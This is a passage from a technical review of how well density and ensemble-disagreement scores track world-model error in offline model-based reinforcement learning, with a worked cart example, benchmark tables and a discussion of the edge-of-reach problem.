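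A model can also be wrong close to its data, for example when the outcomes are noisy. If the bumps had a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.02, an average over 25 nearby transitions would typically miss the true mean by 0.1 instead of 0.004. The density score would be the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the outcomes.

The model may be too simple. Suppose the log covers forces from −20 to 20 newtons evenly, and the engineer fits a straight line through the origin. The line can't bend where the wheels start to slip, so the fitted slope is about 0.04. At 12 newtons the model predicts a gain of 0.48 metres per second instead of 0.6, even if the log has many recordings at that force.

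Or the recorded actions may have hardly varied at any given speed. Suppose the driver always pushed with 10 − 5v newtons, give or take a tenth of a newton. A model that ignores the force and predicts 0.5 + 0.75v fits the log almost perfectly. At 1 metre per second, the driver pushed with about 5 newtons. A push of 7 newtons at that speed would produce an error of 0.1, even though it lies only a third of a standard deviation from the nearest record. The Mahalanobis distance would flag this push, but only because the driver's rule is a straight line, which a covariance matrix can represent. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation*, anticipated a similar problem in recorded drone flights, where most segments turned by less than 15 degrees, and sampled new flights with larger turns.

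Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, deal with these gaps by assumption. Their guarantee supposes that the model error never exceeds a constant times the density penalty, plus a fixed remainder, and justifying such a bound takes further assumptions about the environment. The penalty they subtract from the reward is

λ tanh(max(τ − log p(s′, a), 0)),

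where s′ is the predicted next state. They compared five density estimators by how well each one told recorded data from copies with added noise. That is a test for unfamiliar inputs, not for wrong predictions.

Better detectors usually went with better policies, but not on a thinned-out dataset from the hopping robot. On that dataset, a normalising flow was the best detector, but adding it to an existing method only raised the average reward from 95.2 to 95.5. Adding a diffusion model, the weakest detector, raised it to 113.0. Each average comes from three training runs, and the two lower ones have standard deviations of 25 to 30. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model's likelihoods were so low that the penalty stayed near its maximum. If so, the policy improved because it was more cautious in general, since a penalty that is high everywhere does little to identify which predictions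 are wrong.

### When foreign data get a higher likelihood

Density models can also fail at the easier task of recognising unfamiliar inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on pictures of house numbers. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 colour values, so the gap corresponds to a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times higher for the house numbers. VAEs and another type of generative model failed in the same way. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

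Later work linked the effect to simplicity. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that it occurs especially when the out-of-distribution data are simpler than the training data, and *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) cites evidence that likelihood is higher for images that an ordinary compression program can shrink more. A robot that used likelihood to judge how familiar its camera images are might therefore rate a blank wall as more familiar than its training data.

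Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed an explanation based on typical sets. Take 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The density is highest when all of them are 0, about e⁵⁰ times its value at a distance of 10 from that point. But almost every sample lies at a distance close to 10, because the region near the centre has so little volume. An input can thus have a higher density than any real sample and still be unlike all of them. The proposed remedy flags likelihoods that are too high as well as too low:

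u(x) = |log p(x) − L|,

where L is the average log-likelihood of held-out training data. It caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed. The test works best on the average of a batch of inputs, though, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) judged that nobody had yet made it work for single inputs in general. A planning agent needs a verdict on each imagined step. For the cart, with only two numbers, the problem barely arises.

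The objection of Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, applies in any number of dimensions and even to a perfectly estimated density. If f is an invertible change of coordinates, the density of the same point becomes

p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

A point's density depends on which variables are used to record the data. Suppose a cart's recorded velocities are uniform between 0 and 3 metres per second, so all are equally typical. If an engineer logs kinetic energy instead, which is v² joules for a 2-kilogram cart, the density at velocity v becomes 1/(6v). A cart at 0.1 metres per second now looks 30 times more typical than one at 3, although the cart and the accuracy of its model are unchanged. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points by density in almost any order. In two or more dimensions, it can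 even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Concurrent work instead blamed poor density estimates for failures to detect outliers, assuming that normal data and outliers never overlap. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight noise makes the two overlap. They recommend dividing the density by that of a background distribution because the ratio doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but the engineer must then guess how outliers are distributed.

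*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) defends density by explicitly assuming that outliers are uniformly distributed. The best possible detector ranks inputs by the ratio of outlier density to training density. If outliers are uniform, the numerator is constant, and ranking by low training density is optimal. This doesn't refute the objection that density depends on the choice of variables, because outliers that are uniform in velocity aren't uniform in energy. The assumption also fits planning poorly, because an agent searching for high predicted reward doesn't pick its unfamiliar actions uniformly.

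Järve and colleagues also suspected that raw pixels were a poor representation for estimating density, so they fitted a diffusion model to the features of an image classifier and computed likelihoods there. The table lists some of their AUC values for out-of-distribution images that resemble the training images.

| Score on the classifier's features | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet-200 |
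|---|---|---|
| k nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Diffusion model likelihood | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Single bell curve | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60 | 0.51 |

Likelihood became competitive on CIFAR-10 but fell to chance level on ImageNet-200, which has 200 kinds of object. Järve and colleagues suspect their network was too small for that dataset. The nearest-neighbour distance did well on both datasets without such training.

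Estimating density on a network's features has its own problem, because the network learns only features that help with its task. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUC of 0.54. In 2026, researchers were still trying to fix the likelihood failure. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches it through entropy, and *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives it as the reason generative models are worse than dedicated detectors at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

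### A novelty detector for a visual world model

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a VAE's reconstruction error instead of likelihood. They added the VAE to DINO-WM, a world model whose encoder is DINOv2, a pretrained vision network. They trained the VAE on latent states of the images used to train the world model, so that both would have the same gaps.

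The planner samples many action sequences from a bell curve, predicts where each one leads, and refits the curve to the cheapest sequences until it settles. The cost of a sequence is

L = L_goal + w Σ L_VAE(zᵢ),

where L_goal is the squared difference between the final predicted latent state and that of a goal image, and L_VAE(zᵢ) is the reconstruction error of each predicted state along the way. The weight w sets how strongly the planner avoids novelty.

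Jing and Boularias tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes small particles, pushes a rope or moves a cloth. They deliberately kept the training sets small so that the world model would be imperfect, using 100 random 20-image sequences for the particles, 1,000 for the rope and 100 random five-image sequences for the cloth. They measured success by the Chamfer distance between the final positions of the simulated particles that make up the objects and the goal positions, averaged over five scenes per task, where a lower distance is better.

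| Task | w = 0 (plain DINO-WM) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7 per cent for the particles, 27 per cent for the rope and 42 per cent for the cloth. Choosing the weight on the same scores that are reported inflates these headline results. With w fixed at 0.25, the gain on the rope is 18 per cent. The cloth results jump up and down as w rises, and with five scenes and no error bars it is hard to tell a real effect of the weight from chance. Jing and Boularias suggest that a large weight leaves the goal with too little influence.

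They also report that, with the detector, the predicted images looked closer to what then happened. They did not measure whether reconstruction error tracks model error. The VAE scores only the predicted state, so it can miss a wrong prediction that resembles a logged state. For example, the model predicts that a push of 40 newtons will bring the cart from rest to 2 metres per second. That velocity is well within the logged range, so a detector like this would not flag the prediction. Tumay and colleagues include the action in their score, which would catch this case. Jing and Boularias point out that their own method discourages the planner from entering unseen states, whether or not the predictions there are right.

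### Keeping a whole trajectory near the data

Checking each action separately can also lead an agent into a trap. At 2.9 metres per second, a push of 10 newtons is within the cart's log. But it takes the cart to 3.4 metres per second, where the log contains no actions at all, so whatever the agent does next is unfamiliar. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, designed a score that accounts for this. For an environment without noise, it is

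G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of max over t ≥ 0 of [−log P(sₜ, aₜ)],

where P is the density of the training data. G is the worst unfamiliarity that the agent will meet from here on if it acts as carefully as possible. If the log is uniform, P is 1/60 everywhere inside it and −log P is 4.1. Ignoring the bumps, G is also 4.1 for a push of 1 newton at 2.9 metres per second, since the agent can brake afterwards. For a push of 10 newtons it is infinite.

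The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system can stay near a resting point. Here, the same idea is used to keep the agent near the data. If G(s, a) is at most −log c, there is always a next action that keeps G at or below that level, so the agent can stay indefinitely where the density is at least c. A plain density check doesn't guarantee this, even with a longer planning horizon. Kang and colleagues show that for any horizon there is a dataset on which the plain check leads to a state of almost zero density, even with perfect knowledge of the environment.

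To compute G, the program starts from −log P and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max{−log P(s, a), min over a′ of γG(s′, a′)},

where s′ is the next state. With γ = 1 this converges to the definition above. In practice a normalising flow estimates P, neural networks represent G and the most careful next action, and the recorded transitions supply s′. Errors in these networks weaken the guarantee. With γ below 1, which counts distant dangers as smaller than they are, the guaranteed density also shrinks for later steps.

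The result depends on the policy that collected the data. In one example, the system spirals outwards unless a controller corrects it. The agent could remain in only a tiny part of the data's densest region when the recorded actions were random and mostly small, but in most of the densest region when a stabilising controller had chosen them.

Kang and colleagues used G to restrict a planner on a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated diabetes patient. With five training runs per task and the best threshold for each method, this planner earned more reward than planners restricted by plain density or ensemble variance. On the hopping robot, a loose threshold let the robot fall over, and a very strict one kept it near the data but made it stand still instead of reaching its goal. They couldn't directly measure whether the system had left the data, so they counted failures such as falls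 instead. They also acknowledge that staying near the data doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. For example, if the cart's model is a straight line fitted to forces up to 20 newtons, it will still be wrong at 12 newtons even if G keeps the cart inside the log indefinitely.

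## How closely do the scores track actual model error?

Disagreement and density are only stand-ins for model error, so researchers test them by measuring the error itself and comparing the two.

### Measuring the error

In a simulated environment, a researcher can measure the world model's error by replaying its rollout in the true simulator. As the model produces the rollout, a program records the score at each step. The program sets the simulator to each imagined state, applies the same action, and compares the simulator's next state with the model's. For a 40-newton push on a stationary cart, the simulator returns a speed of 0.6 metres per second and the model predicts 2, so the program pairs the score for that push with an error of 1.4 metres per second. Each comparison starts from the imagined state, so earlier drift in the rollout doesn't count towards the error.

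Lu and colleagues replayed rollouts in this way with MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The simulator could process almost all of the imagined states, even though some might never occur on the robot. The researchers only had to clip extreme values to between −10 and 10.

Their simulated robots move without random noise, so one replay is enough to find the true outcome. On the cart's bumpy track, a bump could make a replay differ from the model's prediction by 0.02 metres per second, even if the model error were only 0.005. Averaging 100 replays would reduce the effect of the bumps to 0.002. Without averaging, a score that measured only the bumps would seem to track model error.

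Researchers can't put a physical robot into a state the model imagined, so they compare the model's predictions with recordings held out of training. This tests only the states and actions in those recordings.

The scores must also be compared with model error itself. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) instead compared disagreement with the closeness of the nearest obstacle, as measured by a simulated laser sensor, and found a linear correlation of just 0.108 over about 50,000 states. Disagreement was thus a poor warning of collisions, but it may still have tracked model error, because a model can be accurate right next to a wall.

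### Order and size

Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores and the errors. Linear correlation, also called Pearson correlation, measures how closely a plot of score against error follows a straight line. Suppose the cart's model makes errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.4 metres per second, and the scores for these predictions are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003, 0.004 and 0.005. The rank correlation is 1, but the linear correlation is 0.84 because the errors rise by larger and larger amounts while the scores rise in equal steps.

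You can't tell from either number that the last score is 280 times smaller than the error. Multiplying all the scores by 280 would correct the last but make the first 28 times too large. Even a linear correlation of 1 would not give the size of an error, because multiplying every score by ten or adding a constant to every score doesn't change the correlation.

Some uses, such as cutting rollouts short, only require the scores to rank predictions by error. An engineer can then set the threshold using predictions whose errors are known. A reward penalty also depends on the size of the scores, because the guarantee of Yu and colleagues requires a score at least as large as the model error. Their penalty weight λ can correct a score that is off by a constant factor, but not by a factor that varies from prediction to prediction.

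Lu and colleagues reported both rank and linear correlations. They considered rank correlation the better measure of a score's statistical power because outliers and the shape of the score's distribution affect it less. When two scores have the same rank correlation but different linear correlations, their values must be distributed differently.

### Six scores on two simulated robots

In 2021, Lu and colleagues made the first broad comparison of these scores. They used HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. The public D4RL collection has several logs for each robot, recorded by policies ranging from random to expert.

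In their first test, they trained an ensemble on one log and had it predict the transitions in the others. This tests the scores on data from unfamiliar policies, but those policies had not been optimized against the model. For the second test, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty, picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed their imagined rollouts in the simulator. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the squared prediction error, and then the linear correlation. The values are averages over all logs, with 12 random seeds.

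| Score | HalfCheetah, other policies' data | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other policies' data | Hopper, exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.55 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Maximum pairwise difference | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
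| Maximum predicted variance | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out KL divergence | 0.03 / 0.11 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

The first four scores performed similarly, while the last two were almost unrelated to the error on HalfCheetah. Both weak scores involve a random draw, which adds noise. Lu and colleagues also point out that likelihoods are very sensitive, and that the leave-one-out score was designed for agents with far less data.

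On HalfCheetah, the rank correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and model error fell from 0.82 to 0.61 when the data came from exploitative policies. On Hopper it stayed at 0.79. The drop matters because a penalty is supposed to prevent the errors that these policies exploit. The results may also overstate how well the scores track error under a penalty, since the exploitative policies were trained without one. Training with a penalty pushes a policy away from high scores and toward errors that the score misses.

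Lu and colleagues also compared the scores with a surprise score, the negative log-likelihood of the true next state. On other policies' data, the ensemble standard deviation's rank correlation with this surprise score rose to 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Hopper. Part of this agreement is automatic, because the negative log-likelihood contains the logarithm of the predicted variance. A model that predicts more noise will often have both a higher ensemble standard deviation and a higher surprise score, regardless of its error.

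Adding ensemble members did not reliably make the scores track model error more closely. The best ensemble size depended on the robot, the log and the score, and a larger ensemble sometimes raised the rank correlation while lowering the linear correlation.

### What an alarm would get right

Within a single imagined rollout, large errors tended to come in short spikes, so Lu and colleagues also tested each score as a detector. They first labelled the largest errors as the events to detect, then repeated the test using the state-action pairs farthest from their nearest neighbour in the log.

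They reported the AUC and the average precision. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured each time lowering the alarm threshold catches another event. An alarm that went off at random would have an average precision equal to the share of data points that are events. The table shows the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both robots.

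| Events | AUC for errors | Average precision for errors | AUC for distance from the data | Average precision for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 per cent | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Top 5 per cent | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Top 1 per cent | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

As the events become rarer, the AUC rises but the average precision falls. The AUC is calculated by comparing events with ordinary predictions one pair at a time, so it doesn't reflect how many ordinary predictions could trigger false alarms.

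An average precision of 0.40 for the top 5 per cent of errors is eight times the chance level, but most alarms would still be false at a typical threshold. Suppose 50 of 1,000 predictions are error spikes, and the detector catches 30 of them with a precision of 0.4. It then raises 75 alarms, 45 of them false. If a better model produced only 5 spikes per 1,000 predictions, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the detector would catch 3 spikes and raise about 47 false alarms, so only 6 per cent of its alarms would be real. An engineer therefore can't assume that precision will stay the same on a system where errors are rarer.

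The ensemble standard deviation detected errors better than it detected distance from the data, while the two weak scores did the opposite. For the top 5 per cent, the variance of log-likelihoods had an AUC of 0.67 for errors and 0.76 for distance. Within a single Hopper rollout, the model was wrong at one point close to the logged data and accurate at another point far from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that some methods may have succeeded because their policies could learn from accurate predictions outside the logged data.

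### Right order, wrong size

More recent evidence on the size of errors comes from ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained a policy for it inside a world model, penalizing ensemble disagreement. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model on 20 separate 400-step trajectories from ten recorded 20-second episodes.

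Over the first 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Errors tend to grow during a rollout, so the step count alone would also correlate with them. Singh found that disagreement ranked errors better than the step count did for all rollout lengths of 8 steps or more. The comparison with the size of the model's predicted change at each step, another signal that needs no ensemble, was less clear-cut. On 70 shorter segments, disagreement's linear correlation with the error was 0.28 higher. On whole trajectories, its rank correlation was 0.31 higher, but Singh's planned test for these used linear correlation and was inconclusive.

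The disagreement was much too small. If it were a correct standard deviation for normally distributed errors, 68 per cent of errors would lie within it, but at one step only 16 per cent did. Singh calculated that the disagreement would have to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68 per cent at one step, 31 times larger at 100 steps and 42 times larger at 368 steps. A constant penalty weight can correct for the one-step factor, but not for a factor that grows with the length of the rollout. Part of the growth occurs because the released program feeds all ensemble members the same averaged prediction during rollouts.

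Even a separate correction for each rollout length did not fully solve the problem. When Singh fitted the corrections on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation. But very large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. At 100 steps, only 84 per cent of errors fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95 per cent.

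The ensemble's design contributes to the shortfall. Each of its five members shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others, so they have little room to disagree. Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on recordings held out of training. The one-step mean squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied with shared networks, and 2.6 times with fully separate members. Both figures come from only four trajectories.

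The predicted variances were even less useful. The released code draws a next state from a member's bell curve and penalises its squared distance from the recorded state y. On average this loss is

(μ − y)² + σ²,

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy or wrong the prediction is. The predicted standard deviations were 1,827 times smaller than the errors at one step. An engineer therefore can't assume that the maximum predicted variance, which ranked errors fairly well in the tests by Lu and colleagues, will do so in a model trained with a different loss.

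Singh tested one robot with one gait and could not determine which recordings the released model had been trained on. Singh also did not train a policy, so the study can't show how much the scores' wrong sizes matter for control.

Tuning experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that the differences between scores can matter. An automatic search chose the score, the penalty weight, the rollout length and the number of ensemble members for twelve logs from three robots. It selected the ensemble standard deviation for six logs, and the ensemble variance and the maximum predicted variance for three each. On Hopper, the ensemble variance never led to high returns, although the standard deviation did. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so the two rank predictions almost identically, but they differ in how much more heavily they penalise the worst predictions than mildly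 doubtful ones.

The tuned agents reached an average return of 65.2, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Yu and colleagues' original method reached 34.2. The best penalty weights ranged from 0.21 to 39, and the best rollout lengths from 5 to 47 steps. A single setup for all twelve logs reached 49.0, using the ensemble standard deviation, 20-step rollouts and an automatic rule for the penalty weight. Several settings changed together in these experiments, so the gains don't measure how well the scores track errors.

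### Near the data and far from it

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how much the ranking depends on the agent's actions, using five separately trained models of a simulated running cheetah. All five belong to the PreJEPA family and share a fixed image encoder, so their predicted latent states are directly comparable. Vakalis ran the same actions in each model and in the environment, then compared the predicted latent state with the encoding of the real outcome.

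The five models' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with model error when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but with random actions the correlation was 0.027, indistinguishable from zero. In a follow-up experiment, Vakalis varied the starting situations and the later actions separately, and disagreement ranked the errors less accurately as either became less familiar.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) found a similar pattern in a maze that an agent navigates from camera images. The paper divided positions into three zones by their distance from an expert's recorded positions, then sorted predictions by disagreement and compared their errors over 15 steps. Close to the expert's positions, higher disagreement generally meant a larger error. Farther away, the relationship was weaker, and error no longer rose steadily with disagreement. The paper recommends using disagreement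 to choose where to collect data, which doesn't require an exact estimate of each error.

A high overall correlation between score and error can hide poor ranking among predictions that are all far from the data. Suppose half of the predictions are near the data and accurate, while the other half are far away and wrong. A score that separates the two halves perfectly but orders the predictions within each half at random still has a rank correlation of 0.75 with error. It would work well for ending rollouts that stray far from the data, but it wouldn't help a planner choose the less risky of two unfamiliar actions.

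Frauenknecht and colleagues take a more favourable view of disagreement in their 2026 position paper, arguing that epistemic uncertainty is a good indicator of model error if the model has enough capacity to represent the environment. In their example, uncertainty and error are both low near the training data and high away from it. They use the score to mark out a trusted region, so it has to separate good predictions from bad ones but doesn't have to rank the bad ones. Their argument depends on the assumption about capacity, which the cart's straight-line models don't meet. Models that learn from images can have another problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement fell during some rollouts while the predictions drifted further from reality.

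### Adding a density score

Adding a measure of distance might help if disagreement is unreliable far from the training data. Vakalis tried a fixed formula that gives equal weight to the disagreement percentile and to distance from the training data in the model's features. In the PreJEPA family, the combination raised the overall rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula to three models from each of two other families, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

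| Score | Rank correlation, TD-MPC2 | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

The combination was slightly worse than disagreement alone in both families, and distance alone was much worse. These figures pool familiar and unfamiliar situations, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.678 for task actions. The study covers only two simulated tasks, and both transfer tests use the same one. The result is evidence against this formula, but a different way of combining the two signals might still work.

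Density scores can track model error more closely when they evaluate the predicted outcome given the current state. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to remove noise added to recorded next states, using the current state as input. The score is the size of the correction the network makes to a world model's prediction. A large correction suggests that the environment could not have reached the predicted state.

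On two simulated navigation tasks, this score separated the more accurate half of the predictions from the less accurate half with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.69. A single bell curve fitted to valid states reached 0.65 and 0.63. The score's average precision was also 0.80 and 0.69, but these values are not directly comparable with the 0.40 in the table of error spikes, because half of the predictions here count as wrong and a random alarm would score 0.50.

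Alrasheed and colleagues also tried to catch errors by inferring the action from the predicted change in state and comparing it with the action taken. The method did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49. The world model took the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions were usually consistent with that action.

The four scores that worked for Lu and colleagues differed by at most 0.04 in rank correlation on HalfCheetah. Switching to exploitative policies lowered the correlation by about 0.2 for all four. In the experiment by Vakalis, switching from task actions to random ones lowered the correlation by 0.65. After ruling out the weak scores, an engineer will therefore probably learn more by testing one of the others on states and actions that the agent will visit than by comparing further variants on the original log.

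## Does better control show that a score detects model error?

Benchmark results are easier to obtain than direct measurements of model error, so researchers often use them as evidence that a score detects such error. They reason that if an agent earns more reward when it penalises disagreement, then disagreement must indicate where the model is wrong. This argument is most convincing when removing only the score makes the agent perform worse.

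### WIMLE: weighting imagined transitions

Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *WIMLE* on an agent that learns less from uncertain predictions. The agent has seven world models. Each takes a state, an action and some random numbers, and outputs one possible next state and reward. For each recorded transition, the training program tries several sets of random numbers, keeps the one whose output is closest to the recorded outcome, and adjusts the network to bring that output closer still. Other random numbers can still produce other outcomes. If a damp track made the cart's wheels slip on some pushes of 10 newtons but not on others, the model could predict either outcome, while a single bell curve would centre on an average of the two, which never happens.

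For each imagined transition, the program draws four outputs from every model. It computes the standard deviation of all 28 for the reward and for each number in the state, and averages these into a single score σ. It then multiplies the transition's contribution to the agent's loss by

w = 1/(1 + σ).

A σ of 0.02 gives a weight of 0.98, and a σ of 1 gives 0.5. Real transitions always have a weight of 1.

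Aghabozorgi and colleagues tested their agent, WIMLE, on 40 simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. On 14 tasks for a humanoid robot, its average score after a million steps was 0.90, where 1 is the target for success. The best competitor, SimbaV2, which has no world model, reached 0.80. WIMLE solved eight of these tasks and SimbaV2 solved five. On ten tasks with a simulated human hand and arm, SimbaV2 scored slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.98 for WIMLE.

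These systems differ in many ways, but one experiment changes only the weights. Setting every weight to 1 slowed learning on a humanoid running task, with five training runs. Early in training, the unweighted agent could do worse than a version with no world model. The score clearly affects the result, but setting every weight to 1 also gives imagined data more influence overall. A stricter control would give all imagined transitions the same reduced weight, or shuffle the weights among them. If either worked as well as the original weights, the agent would have benefited from relying less on its models in general, rather than from identifying their errors.

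The world models matter too. When Aghabozorgi and colleagues kept the weights but switched to ordinary bell-curve models, the agent did much worse.

The theoretical analysis gives another reason the weights could help. Suppose an agent estimates future reward as a weighted sum of features, and learns from targets with independent noise that averages to zero. Weighting each target by the inverse of its variance then gives the least variable estimate. This holds whatever causes the noise, so the benefit would remain with a perfect model of a random environment, where there are no model errors to detect. The theorem doesn't cover errors that fail to average to zero, as model errors often do. For example, the cart's model always overestimates the effect of 40 newtons.

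### Replacing the model with the real dynamics

If a penalty works by detecting model error, the agent shouldn't need it when the model is perfect. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many offline methods train the agent on short rollouts that start from logged states, because errors build up over longer ones. Sims and colleagues kept this procedure but used the simulator itself to generate every next state and reward. Because there was no uncertainty about the dynamics, the penalty was zero everywhere.

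They compared the results with those of MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises disagreement about the reward and estimated value that follow an action. The table gives MOBILE's score with a learned model and then the score with the true dynamics, averaged over six training runs. Walker2d is a two-legged walking robot. The medium data come from a partly trained policy, the mixed data come from the training of such a policy, and the medium-expert data combine the medium data with recordings from an expert.

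| Robot | Medium | Mixed | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 → 72.2 | 71.7 → 72.2 | 108.2 → 84.9 |
| Hopper | 106.6 → 17.2 | 103.9 → 71.5 | 112.6 → 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 → 7.2 | 89.9 → 7.9 | 115.2 → 7.7 |

The average fell from 96.7 to 38.5. On five of the nine datasets, an agent trained with perfect predictions scored below 20.

### How the agent fails without any model error

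These agents learn a value Q(s,a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s. Each transition moves this estimate towards

r + γQ(s′,a′),

where a′ is the action that the policy would take next. The update corrects the value at s by using the value at s′. If a state appears in the training data only as s′, its own value is never corrected, but it still affects the values of other states. Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if a rollout can arrive there at its last step but, under any policy, no sooner.

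Suppose an environment has three states, A, B and C, and the log contains only A. In A, the agent can wait, which earns a reward of 1, or move to B. From B it can only move to C, where it stays forever. It earns nothing after leaving A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and leaving is worth 0.

Rollouts start in A and last two steps. They can reach B after one step but C only after two, so no rollout contains an action taken in C. If the value network's initial guess for C is 20, the updates lead to

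Q(B, move) = 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18

Q(A, move) = 0 + 0.9 × 18 = 16.2.

Because 16.2 is more than 10, the agent leaves A and gives up all its reward, even though every predicted state and reward was correct. With three-step rollouts, the agent would also act in C and receive no reward there. Repeated updates would lower C's value from 20 to 18, then to 16.2, and eventually to almost 0.

A penalty can fix this policy without detecting a model error. Suppose the ensemble's average prediction for the move from B to C is correct, but its members disagree because the log contains no such move. If the agent subtracts 10 from the reward for that move, Q(B, move) drops to 8 and Q(A, move) to 7.2, so the agent stays in A. A researcher who saw only the higher reward might wrongly conclude that the score had detected a prediction error.

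In this example C's value stays at 20, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so raising the values of A and B can also raise C's, which then raises the next targets. When Sims and colleagues trained an agent on a learned model of Walker2d without a penalty, its value estimates rose above 10¹⁰. With a discount factor of 0.99, only rewards of about 10⁸ per step could justify such values. The model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the real ones, so wrongly predicted rewards can't explain the increase.

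They also built a simple task in which a point moves across a plane by exactly the step the agent chooses. Training on ten-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes produced the same failure. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states fixed the failure, even though this changed the values of just 0.4 per cent of states during training.

### The remedy and its limits

Sims and colleagues propose Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL), which has no penalty for uncertain dynamics. It trains an ensemble of value networks, usually ten, and uses their lowest estimate in every update:

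Qₙ(s,a) ← r + γ minᵢ Qᵢ(s′,a′).

The networks tend to disagree most where no update has corrected them, so taking the minimum lowers those values most. If three networks estimate 20, 5 and −2 for C, the target uses −2, and the agent has no reason to leave A. On the nine datasets, RAVL averaged 93.8 with learned models, slightly below MOBILE's 96.7. With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0, and its lowest score was 76.4.

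Sims and colleagues conclude that existing penalties help mostly by accident, because the penalties are usually high far from the log, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. Their direct evidence for this overlap is moderate. On three datasets, the penalty that Yu, Thomas and colleagues used in MOPO had linear correlations of 0.27 to 0.49 with the variance of RAVL's value networks.

The experiment also removes both the penalty and the model error, so it doesn't show what a penalty does without model error. To test that, a researcher could take the next states from the simulator but still subtract a learned ensemble's disagreement from the reward. If the agent recovered, the penalty would be helping without detecting errors in the training data.

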